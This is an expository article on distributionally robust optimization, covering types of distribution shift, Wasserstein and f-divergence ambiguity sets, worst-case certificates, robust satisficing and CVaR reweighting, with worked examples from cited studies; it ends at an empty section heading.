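# Which distribution shifts distributionally robust training can and cannot protect against

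## Distribution shift and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training predictive models to handle possible distribution shifts, which are differences between the probability distribution behind the training data and the one the model encounters in use. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error on the training data. DRO instead minimizes average error under the worst distribution in a set chosen by the developer, called the ambiguity set or uncertainty set.

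In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. This drop could have several causes. Maryland may have more of the people whom the classifier already got wrong in West Virginia, in which case giving such people more weight in training may help. People with the same demographics may be employed at different rates in the two states, and then the developer may need labelled data from Maryland or better features. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data, and then someone has to survey them.

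### The two training objectives

Let X stand for the inputs, here a person's demographic record, and Y for the label, here employed or not. A model $f_\theta$ with parameters θ turns an input into a prediction. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model under a distribution Q is its expected loss when inputs and labels come from Q:

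$$R_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)]$$

The training data come from the source distribution P (West Virginia), and the classifier is used on data from the target distribution (Maryland). With the loss just described, risk is the error rate, so the classifier's risk was 0.30 under the source and 0.39 under the target.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It takes the n training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and solves

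$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The sum approximates the risk under P, and does so well with enough data, but the formula does not involve any other distribution. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that ERM implicitly assumes that the target distribution is the same as the source.

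DRO replaces the single average with a worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; R_Q(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set and Q runs over its members. For a given θ, the inner part of the formula gives the model's risk under the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ where it does worst. The outer part chooses the θ that makes this worst-case risk smallest. Researchers often describe this as a game in which an imaginary adversary picks the distribution after the learner has picked the model.

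The two objectives can select different models. Suppose that half the people in the source are 30 years old and half are 40. Model A errs on 10% of the 30-year-olds and 30% of the 40-year-olds, so its risk under the source is 20%. Model B errs on 22% of both. ERM selects A. Now let the ambiguity set contain every distribution in which 40-year-olds make up between 20% and 80% of the population and the distribution within each age group is unchanged. The worst case for A is a population with 80% 40-year-olds, where it errs on 26%. B still errs on 22%, so DRO selects B. If the population does not change, B's error rate is two percentage points higher than A's.

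Many ambiguity sets take the form of a ball around the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, a paper on a software library for these methods, write it as

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : d(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\hat{P}_n$ is the distribution that gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n, d is some measure of the difference between two distributions, and ε is the radius. With a radius of zero (and a d that is zero only for identical distributions) the ball contains nothing but the training data, and DRO becomes ERM. At the opposite extreme the set contains every distribution over the possible data points, and all that matters is the single worst point. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accordingly place DRO between stochastic optimization, which takes one distribution as known, and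 robust optimization, which does without probabilities altogether.

The worst-case idea predates machine learning. Wald (1945) applied it to statistical decisions in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and in 1958 Herbert Scarf used it to calculate how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea from Scarf through Soyster's robust optimization of 1973 to the ambiguity sets of the 2010s, and list maxmin expected utility, a theory of choice under unknown probabilities, among the theoretical foundations. In supervised learning, the work that Hu and colleagues cite on balls of this kind begins with Bagnell in 2005 and becomes more frequent in the 2010s.

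Not all of that work was about shift. Hu and colleagues note that several of the best-known papers shrink the radius as the number of training examples grows. Those papers assume the target distribution matches the source, and guard against sampling error. Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed because they want protection against a real change between training and use. The formula looks the same, but a radius that shrinks to zero offers no lasting protection against the difference between West Virginia and Maryland.

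### Kinds of shift

Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, define the general problem as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test. Their example is a spam filter that fails on spam unlike the spam used to build it. The finer categories come from splitting the joint distribution into two factors, which one can do in two ways:

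$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

P(X) gives how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given input. P(Y) gives the proportion of each class, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like within each class.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not.

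In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. In the standard example, more patients have flu during a flu season, but the symptoms flu produces stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes this assumption as suited to problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, two people with identical census records, one in each state, have different chances of holding a job. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, user behavior and unrecorded factors among the causes. Some authors use the term only when P(X) stays fixed. The wider sense, any change in P(Y|X), is more useful here because P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. Many papers call this a Y|X shift.

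A different vocabulary starts from groups. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat the data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. If $P_g$ is the distribution within domain or group g and $w_g$ is its share of the data, the whole is

$$P = \sum_g w_g P_g$$

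A subpopulation shift changes the shares $w_g$ but not any $P_g$. In a WILDS dataset for classifying land use from satellite images, a standard model correctly classified 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. Combined accuracy over the two regions would fall if the share of African images rose, even if no image became harder to classify.

An unseen group has no examples in the training data, such as pensioners when the data cover only people of working age. A new domain is a source of data that the training set lacks. For example, Koh and colleagues use tissue slides from five hospitals, train a tumor detector on slides from some of them, and test it on slides from a hospital left out of training. In the mixture formula, both the unseen group and the new domain have a share that is zero in training and positive in use. Rare and absent groups are not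 sharply distinct, since Koh and colleagues note that a test domain may appear in the training data at a very low frequency. The satellite dataset is a hybrid because its training and test images cover the same regions, but the test images come from later years.

### One shift, several descriptions

Not every real shift belongs to exactly one of these types, partly because of arithmetic. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an outbreak in which a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 80% of sick patients cough and 20% of healthy ones do. Before the outbreak, 100 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic are sick. Then 80 sick and 180 healthy patients cough, so a patient with a cough has the disease with a probability of 80/260, or about 31%. During the outbreak, 500 of every 1,000 are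 sick. Now 400 sick and 100 healthy patients cough, so the probability rises to 400/500, or 80%.

The outbreak is a pure label shift when described through P(Y) and P(X|Y). When it is described through P(X) and P(Y|X), both factors change, because coughing has gone from 26% of patients to 50% and the probability that a coughing patient is sick has changed too. It is also a subpopulation shift if the two groups are the sick and the healthy. All of these descriptions are correct, but the choice between them matters for training, because an ambiguity set that lets only P(X) vary excludes the outbreak, while one that lets the class proportions vary far enough includes it.

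The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label. For example, if every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, increasing the proportion of cats changes P(X) and P(Y) but not P(Y|X).

Real shifts also occur in combination. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses shifts that consist of a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls joint shifts, in which several components change at once, the most realistic category; a remedy designed only for covariate shift, or only for concept shift, cannot deal with the combined effect.

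The type of a shift also depends on which variables the data collectors recorded. Suppose Maryland had more full-time students than West Virginia, but the census extract did not record who was a student. Young people with identical records would be employed at different rates in the two states, which is a concept shift. Adding a student column to X may turn the difference into a covariate shift, with more students in one state but the same employment rate among students in both. This is why Cai and colleagues suggest looking for additional features when P(Y|X) has changed.

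### Measuring the distance between distributions

A ball around the training data has to be defined with a measure of distance, and the two most common measures can give opposite answers. Both measures are easiest to understand using the earlier toy population, half aged 30 and half aged 40.

The support of a distribution is the region to which it gives positive probability, here the ages 30 and 40. The likelihood ratio of a data point is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. If the target has 20% 30-year-olds and 80% 40-year-olds, the ratios are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Weighting model A's losses of 0.10 and 0.30 by these ratios and averaging over the source gives 0.26, the model's risk under the target. A developer who knew the ratios could therefore compute the risk in the new population without any new examples.

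An f-divergence combines these ratios into one number by averaging, under the source, a convex function of the ratio that is zero when the ratio is 1. For the chi-square divergence, the function is the squared difference between the ratio and 1. It equals 0.6² = 0.36 for both ages, so the divergence is 0.36.

Reweighting a source of 30- and 40-year-olds cannot produce a target in which half the people are 30 and half are 41, even though the shift seems small. The source gives age 41 a probability of zero, so the ratio at that age would require dividing by zero. Hu and colleagues include this limit in their definition of an f-divergence ball, which admits only distributions that give zero probability wherever the source does.

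The Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, gives quite different results for the same case. For the population with the 41-year-olds, half of the mass moves by one year, so the distance is 0.5 years. For the 20/80 population, 30% of the mass moves from age 30 to age 40, so the distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 years, six times as far. This calculation requires a sensible distance between individual data points. That is easy to define for ages, but it is much less obvious how far apart two photographs are, or how much distance a change of label should add.

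The main families of ambiguity set follow from these measures. Reweighting sets contain the distributions that make existing examples more or less common, usually within a limit on an f-divergence. Movement sets contain the distributions reached by moving the data a small average distance, usually within a limit on the Wasserstein distance. Mixture sets contain the distributions that combine known groups or domains in new proportions. The best-known method of this kind is group DRO, which trains for the worst of several labelled groups. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the assumption behind mixture sets, which is that each new domain is a weighted average of the training domains. Under this assumption, prediction in new domains becomes an instance of DRO. The families have many variants, and the library of Liu and colleagues implements 14 formulations, including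 several hybrids that combine more than one measure of distance.

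## What the guarantee says inside and outside the ambiguity set

DRO comes with a guarantee that covers every distribution in the ambiguity set. Write $Q^\star$ for the target distribution. If $Q^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, then for any model θ

$$R_{Q^\star}(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the largest risk over a collection that includes $Q^\star$, so it cannot be smaller than the risk under $Q^\star$. This holds however the developer trained the model, and DRO picks the model that makes the right-hand side smallest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call this smallest worst-case value a certificate. The developer can compute it before seeing any target data. In the earlier example with 30- and 40-year-olds, the certificate is model B's error rate of 22%.

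### What the certificate leaves open

Even with the certificate, the robust model can do worse than ERM's model on the target. If w is the share of 40-year-olds, ERM's model, A, errs on 10% + 20% × w of people, and the robust model, B, errs on 22%. A is therefore better whenever w is below 60%, which covers two thirds of the ambiguity set's range of 20% to 80%. At w = 30%, for example, A errs on 16%. DRO guarantees only that the robust model does at least as well as ERM's model on the distribution in the set where ERM's model does worst.

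Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, give a starker case. The source data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, although values up to 2 are possible. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The other has a loss of 0 below the value 1 and a large loss, say 10, at 1 and above. ERM selects the second model because its training loss is zero. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.02 is large enough to include a distribution in which the top fifth of the data has moved up to 1, since those points move by 0.1 on average and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The second model's worst-case risk is then at least 0.2 × 10 = 2, so DRO selects the first. But the ball also contains the source distribution, and if the data don't shift, the DRO model has a loss of 1 while the ERM model has a loss of 0.

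DRO and ERM can also select the same model. Hu and colleagues prove this for f-divergence balls when the loss counts errors, as long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%. The developer then gets a valid certificate for the model ERM would have produced anyway.

The inequality can also hold with a certificate too high to be useful. In Lee and Raginsky's example, the data lie 0.5 away from the value 1 on average. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move all of the data to 1, and the second model's worst-case risk is 10, its maximum loss. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, define a critical radius as the smallest at which some model under consideration has a worst-case risk equal to its maximum loss. Beyond that radius, the model's worst-case risk stays at this maximum regardless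 of the source data, so a certificate for its error rate would guarantee only that the error is at most 100%.

When the loss changes gradually, the certificate can overstate the target risk by only a limited amount. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance that a data point moves, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Lee and Raginsky show that the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball then exceeds the risk on any member by at most 2L times the radius. The factor is 2 because two members can lie on opposite sides of the ball. With L = 1 and a radius of 0.2, the certificate overstates the risk on any target in the ball by at most 0.4, which may be small or large depending on the scale of the loss.

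### Sampling error and real shift

A ball around the training examples can cover sampling error (the distance between the examples and P, the distribution they were drawn from) or a real shift (the distance between P and the target distribution).

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's guarantee is about sampling error. They choose a radius for which the Wasserstein ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β. With that probability the certificate bounds the risk under P, by the same one-line argument as before. The ball works as a confidence region for the source distribution. For data with m dimensions (m above 2) and a large enough sample, its radius is

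$$\epsilon_n(\beta) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/m}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on how quickly extreme values become rare under P. The radius tends to zero as n grows, but slowly. Halving it takes $2^m$ times as many examples, so with ten-dimensional data about a thousand times as many. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster, and *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) is one of several papers that attack the problem. The way out is that the certificate can be valid even when the ball misses P. Azizian and colleagues show, for bounded data and smooth losses, that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ suffices, so that halving it takes only four times the data.

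A radius that covers a shift cannot shrink to zero as the training set grows. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the training examples to the target distribution is at most the sampling error plus the size of the shift. If the sampling error is 0.1 and the shift is 0.5, a radius of 0.6 is certain to include the target. With unlimited data, the sampling error disappears and the required radius falls to 0.5.

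Most classical guarantees concern sampling error, partly for practical reasons. The training examples come from P, so probability theory can bound how far their empirical distribution is likely to be from P. The examples provide no such bound for the target distribution. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, write that when the distribution may shift, the radius also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and that choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem". Classical theory also judges a method by whether it approaches the lowest possible risk under P, which a fixed radius generally prevents. Some proofs also add error terms to the certificate that vanish only when the radius does.

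The radius is also usually tuned to account for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find their own formula too conservative in practice and recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping instead. Both procedures reuse the source data, so they can detect overfitting but not a shift. A radius learned from features of the dataset has the same limitation. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) takes this approach, and its guarantee requires the radius to be at least the distance to the source distribution with a stated probability.

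Some results allow a radius that stays positive. Azizian and colleagues show that if the radius is ε and sampling error accounts for $\epsilon_n$ of it, the certificate covers every target whose squared distance from P is at most $\epsilon(\epsilon - \epsilon_n)$. With ε = 0.5 and $\epsilon_n$ = 0.1, it covers shifts of up to about 0.45. The theorem requires ε to stay below roughly half the critical radius. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends such results without restricting them to a particular range of radii. Lee and Raginsky also fix the radius, but they prove that with enough data, the learned model's worst-case risk comes close to the lowest that any available model could achieve. This result gives little information about how the model performs on one particular target.

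### Targets outside the set

If the target is outside the set, the certificate gives no bound by itself. A developer who also knows how fast the loss can change can still derive one, because a target just outside the ball cannot be much worse than a nearby member. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, turn this idea into bounds on the excess target loss, which is the trained model's risk under the target minus the lowest risk any available model could have there. They assume bounded data, a bounded loss and a Lipschitz constant L that holds for all models. For ERM, the bound is

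$$L\, d(P, Q^\star) \;+\; (J_S - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

where d is the Wasserstein distance, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest risks attainable under the source and the target. The first term is the price of the shift: going from P to $Q^\star$ moves the data by $d(P, Q^\star)$ on average, and each unit of movement adds at most L to the loss. The difference $J_S - J_T$ accounts for one distribution being easier to predict than the other. It is negative if the target is harder, and no training method can change it. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

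For DRO with radius ε, the bound becomes

$$L \min_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon} d(Q, Q^\star) \;+\; \Lambda_\epsilon \;+\; (J_S - J_T) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon$ is the ball of radius ε around P. The distance is now measured from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball, so it is zero if the target is inside. The new term $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is a penalty that measures how much the worst distribution in the ball can raise the risk of the source-optimal model, the one with the lowest risk under P. Increasing the radius never lowers the penalty, which is at most Lε.

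If L = 1, the shift is 0.5 and the radius is 0.2, ERM's shift term is 0.5. The nearest distribution in the ball is 0.3 from the target, so DRO's shift term is 0.3, and the penalty adds at most 0.2. With the largest penalty, DRO's total is 0.5, the same as ERM's. If the source-optimal model's sensitivity is below L, the penalty might be only 0.05, for a total of 0.35.

The upper bounds of 0.35 for DRO and 0.5 for ERM do not show an advantage for DRO, because the derivation of the DRO bound also covers ERM when data are unlimited. First, the robust model's risk under the target exceeds its risk at the nearest member of the ball by at most L times the remaining distance. Second, its risk at that member is no higher than its worst-case risk over the ball. Third, its worst-case risk is no higher than the source-optimal model's, which is $J_S + \Lambda_\epsilon$. The first two steps hold for any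 model, and the third is trivially true for the source-optimal model. With unlimited data ERM finds the source-optimal model, so the bound of 0.35 in the example holds for both methods. Li and colleagues are right that a larger radius reduces the shift term and increases the penalty, but both are terms in an upper bound, so this trade-off does not establish that DRO has a lower loss than ERM on the target.

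### An example with exact losses

Li and colleagues also give an example where one can calculate the losses directly. The model is a single number x between 0 and 1, each data point is a number z, and the loss is |1 − xz|, so L = 1. Every source example has z = 1. ERM picks x = 1, which has zero loss on the source. ERM's excess loss then equals the ERM bound for every target distribution, which proves that no general bound for ERM can have a smaller shift term.

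For any radius ε below 1, DRO gives x = 1, the same choice as ERM, because the worst-case loss 1 − x + εx is lowest there. The DRO bound is never below ERM's.

A different method does change the decision. In robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, the developer sets no radius. Instead the developer names an acceptable loss τ, somewhat above the lowest training loss, and the method looks for the model with the smallest number k such that

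$$R_Q(\theta) \;\le\; \tau + k\, d(Q, \hat{P}_n) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q$$

The risk may exceed τ as the data move away from the training set, but by at most k per unit of distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) showed earlier that a shift adds only a multiple of its distance to the error bound, but the sampling error in that bound shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Li and colleagues remove this drawback. Their bound replaces the L in ERM's bound with k, which is never larger than L, and adds the slack s, the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest training loss.

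In the example, robust satisficing picks x = 1 − s and reaches k = 1 − s. The table shows the results for a radius of 0.2 and a slack of 0.2 when all the target data have the same value of z. ERM's bound equals its excess loss throughout.

| Target value of z | ERM and DRO, excess loss | DRO, bound | Robust satisficing, excess loss | Robust satisficing, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
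| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 |

At z = 1.5, robust satisficing has the highest bound but the lowest loss, so ranking the methods by their bounds would put the best method last. At z = 3, its bound of 1.80 is below ERM's actual loss of 2.00, which proves that it does better than ERM there. An upper bound on one method's loss proves that it does better than another method only if the bound is below the other method's true loss, or below a lower bound on that loss. At z = 0.5, the shift is as large as at z = 1.5 but in the opposite direction, and robust satisficing does worse than ERM.

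### When the size or the direction of the shift is known

A developer who knows nothing about the shift has no principled way to set the radius or the acceptable loss. Li and colleagues therefore study the case where the developer knows one fact about the shift.

Suppose the developer knows how far the target lies from the source but not in which direction. With DRO, setting the radius to that distance puts the target inside the ball and makes the shift term zero. With robust satisficing, the developer sets τ to the highest loss that ERM's model would have anywhere in the same ball. The two methods then have equal penalties, up to sampling error, but robust satisficing still has a shift term of k times the distance, so its bound is higher than DRO's.

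They tested this on a seller who must order stock of two products before knowing demand. Average demand is 50 for each product. A leftover unit costs 1, while a missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. For each size of shift, they drew 500 random directions in which average demand might move, and gave both DRO and robust satisficing the correct size. DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall and fell further behind as the shift grew.

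DRO ordered more of product 2 than ERM did, because running out of it is expensive. This order saved a lot when demand for product 2 rose, but it did worse than ERM's when the rise was mainly in product 1. Apart from a small error in estimating average demand, the target was in the set every time, so the certificate covered even the shifts where DRO did worse than ERM. The ball in this test contained only normal distributions with the original spread. Over an unrestricted Wasserstein ball, DRO would have placed the same order as ERM.

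Now suppose the developer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. The DRO radius is the guessed distance, and τ is the loss of ERM's model at the guessed target. DRO then has the larger penalty, up to sampling error, because its ball extends in all directions while the shift goes in only one. If the guess is too small, DRO also leaves part of the distance uncovered. Robust satisficing has the smaller shift term when the guessed distance is at most 1 − k/L of the true one (40% if L = 1 and k = 0.6). If the guess is correct or too large, DRO's shift term is zero but its penalty is still larger, so the bounds do not determine which method does better. The exception is a shift in exactly the direction that hurts the source-optimal model most. DRO's extra penalty then disappears, and its bound is lower unless the guess is far too small.

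In the two-product test with a known direction, the outcome depended mostly on which product's demand rose. When demand rose for product 2, both DRO and robust satisficing could improve on ERM even if the guessed size of the shift was far below the true size, and robust satisficing could do better than DRO. When demand rose for product 1, the extra stock was of the wrong product. Robust satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew, and DRO also fell behind ERM when the guess was much too large.

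Li and colleagues ran a larger simulation with ten stores that order stock in advance and can later move it between stores or buy emergency supplies at 30 per unit. Demand rose in a known direction. When the guessed size of the shift was too small, both robust methods generally had lower costs than ERM, and robust satisficing had the lowest if the guess was far too small. When the guess was too large, DRO's relative cost depended on the price of advance stock. At 5 per unit, DRO ordered so much that it cost substantially more than ERM and robust satisficing. Its costs after the advance order were already close to zero, so a larger radius could save almost nothing more. At 20 per unit, DRO ordered less stock and could be cheaper than robust satisficing.

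## Reweighting the training data

The distributions in a reweighting set change how common the source examples are but add no new ones. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on everyone in group A, which makes up 90% of the source, and 0.8 on everyone in group B, which makes up the other 10%. Its risk on the source is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If the population changes to half A and half B, the risk rises to 0.45.

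### How the adversary sets the weights

Write $\ell_\theta$ for the model's loss on an example and r for the example's likelihood ratio. Since the risk under Q is the source average of the losses weighted by these ratios, the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball of radius ε is

$$\max_{r \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\,r\,\ell_\theta\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[r] = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(r)] \le \epsilon$$

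where φ is the convex function that defines the divergence. The condition $\mathbb{E}_P[r] = 1$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(r)]$ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Chi-square uses $\varphi(r) = (r-1)^2$ and KL uses $\varphi(r) = r \log r$.

When the mix of A and B changes from 90/10 to 50/50, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for members of A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for members of B. The chi-square divergence is about 1.78 and the KL divergence about 0.51. A ball defined by either divergence contains the new population if its radius is at least that divergence's value.

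The adversary raises the risk by shifting weight from low-loss examples to high-loss ones. Hu and colleagues derive formulas for how steeply the weights rise with the loss. In a KL ball, an example with loss $\ell$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$, where γ shrinks as the radius grows. In a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the weight is 1 plus a multiple of the difference between $\ell$ and the average loss. The worst-case risk is then the average loss plus √ε times the standard deviation of the losses, where ε is the radius. Here the standard deviation is 0.21, so a radius of 1.78 gives 0.17 + 1.33 × 0.21 = 0.45, the risk of the 50/50 population. At larger radii some weights reach zero and the risk formula is no longer exact, but Zhou and Liu (2026) prove in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* that it is still an upper bound.

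### The worst fraction of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the source consists of all of B and an equal number of people from A, so the CVaR is 0.45. This equals the risk of the 50/50 population because CVaR is the worst-case risk over the reweighting set of all distributions with likelihood ratios of at most 1/α, here 5.

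The same set also consists of all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the source. If Q is such a subpopulation, then P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′ for some remainder Q′. Since αQ cannot exceed P anywhere, the ratio of Q to P is at most 1/α. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds 1/α, then P − αQ is never negative, and dividing it by 1 − α gives the remainder Q′.

To train with CVaR, a developer does not have to search through subpopulations. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the dual form

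$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell_\theta - \eta)_+\big] + \eta \right\}$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The number η is a threshold, and losses below it don't count. In the example the best threshold is 0.1, which gives 5 × 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.45. The developer minimizes over θ and η together, and this is a convex problem if the loss is convex in θ. For a chi-square ball, the corresponding expression is

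$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \sqrt{1+\epsilon}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell_\theta - \eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta \right\}$$

CVaR gives all losses above the threshold the same weight, whereas chi-square gives each a weight proportional to its excess over the threshold.

### Label shifts and unlabelled minorities

In a label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so an example's likelihood ratio depends only on its class. The outbreak described earlier, in which the sick go from 100 to 500 of every 1,000 patients, matches the 90/10 example, with the healthy as group A and the sick as group B. CVaR at α = 0.2 covers this shift. In general, a reweighting set contains a label shift if every class in the target also occurs in the source and no class grows by more than the set allows.

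Training against an uncertainty set that contains a label shift may still protect poorly against that shift. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with ERM, with DRO that could weight each example freely, and with DRO that had to use one weight per class. They computed the error rate under the worst class proportions within a KL radius of 0.5, which is about the size of the change from 90/10 to 50/50. On the adult dataset of census records, this error was 30.4% for ERM, 30.4% for free weighting and 19.1% for class weights. Free weighting did worse than ERM on five of the eight datasets. Class weights did best on seven and about as well as ERM on the eighth. However, they usually made more errors than ERM when the proportions did not change (18.7% against 15.3% on adult). In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues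 (2020) also train one classifier for a broad family of label shifts without target data. They report significant improvements over several baselines on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Reweighting can also protect a minority that nobody has labelled, provided the developer knows roughly how large it is. CVaR at level α bounds the risk on every subpopulation that makes up at least α of the source. At α = 0.2, the certificate of 0.45 does not apply to group B, which makes up only 10% of the source. A population made up only of B has a ratio of 10 and a risk of 0.8, and the developer needs α = 0.1 to cover it. A small α makes the objective less reliable statistically because it depends on fewer examples. With 1,000 training examples and α = 0.01, only the ten examples with the highest loss determine the objective.

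Duchi and Namkoong tested how well DRO protects hidden minorities in a set of digit images. They replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones, without marking which were which. The table gives the error on new typewritten digits for ERM and for DRO with a chi-square ball.

| Typewritten share of the training data | ERM error | DRO error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
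| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

When typewritten digits made up 10% of the data, DRO removed about 70% of the errors on them, and errors on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. At shares of 1% and 0.1%, DRO removed only about 14% of the errors on typewritten digits. The radius was 50 under the paper's definition, which halves the chi-square divergence, or 100 under the definition used here. A population made up entirely of a group with source share p is at a chi-square divergence of 1/p − 1 from the source, so the ball includes groups down to about 1% of the data, and the gain at 0.1% was not guaranteed.

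If the size of the minority is unknown, Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by label value into five groups and holding out a fifth of each. The developer then picks the radius that gives the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. In their simulations, this lowered the loss on a hidden minority with little increase in average loss. They note that the formal guarantee still covers only shifts within the chosen radius.

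### When the adversary collects noise

So far, everyone in a group had the same loss. Now suppose that 0.1 and 0.8 are error rates, so the model misclassifies 10% of A and 80% of B. Misclassified people from A make up 9% of the population and those from B make up 8%, for a total of 17%. With α = 0.2, the adversary fills its 20% of the population with all of these people and another 3% whom the model classifies correctly. The worst-case error rate is 0.17/0.2 = 85%, compared with 45% for the 50/50 population.

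The adversary reaches 85% by changing both the group proportions and the error rates within groups. In group A, the share of misclassified people rises from 10% to at least 75%. If the inputs record only group membership, this is a change in P(Y|X). Reweighting input-label pairs can produce such a change only where the training data already contain both labels for the same input. The set therefore includes a reversed label rule only if the training data contain enough examples that contradict the original rule. Where some labels are wrong, the adversary also upweights those examples, because a good model has a high loss on them.

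This freedom can lead DRO to choose the wrong model. A second model that misclassifies 20% of each group errs on 20% of people in the 50/50 population, while the first errs on 45%. But over all pairs, the worst-case error rate at α = 0.2 is 0.2/0.2 = 100% for the second model and 85% for the first, so DRO selects the first, just as ERM does. This agreement with ERM follows from the earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, who attribute it to the lack of any constraint tying the weights of different examples together. With one weight per group, the worst case at α = 0.2 would be 45% for the first model and 20% for the second, so DRO would choose the second.

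In practice, developers train with a smooth stand-in for the error count, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that for binary classification with such a loss, a solution of f-divergence DRO is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss function, which penalizes large losses even more. They conclude that the steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but does not make its error rate robust to shift.

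### Restricting the adversary to inputs

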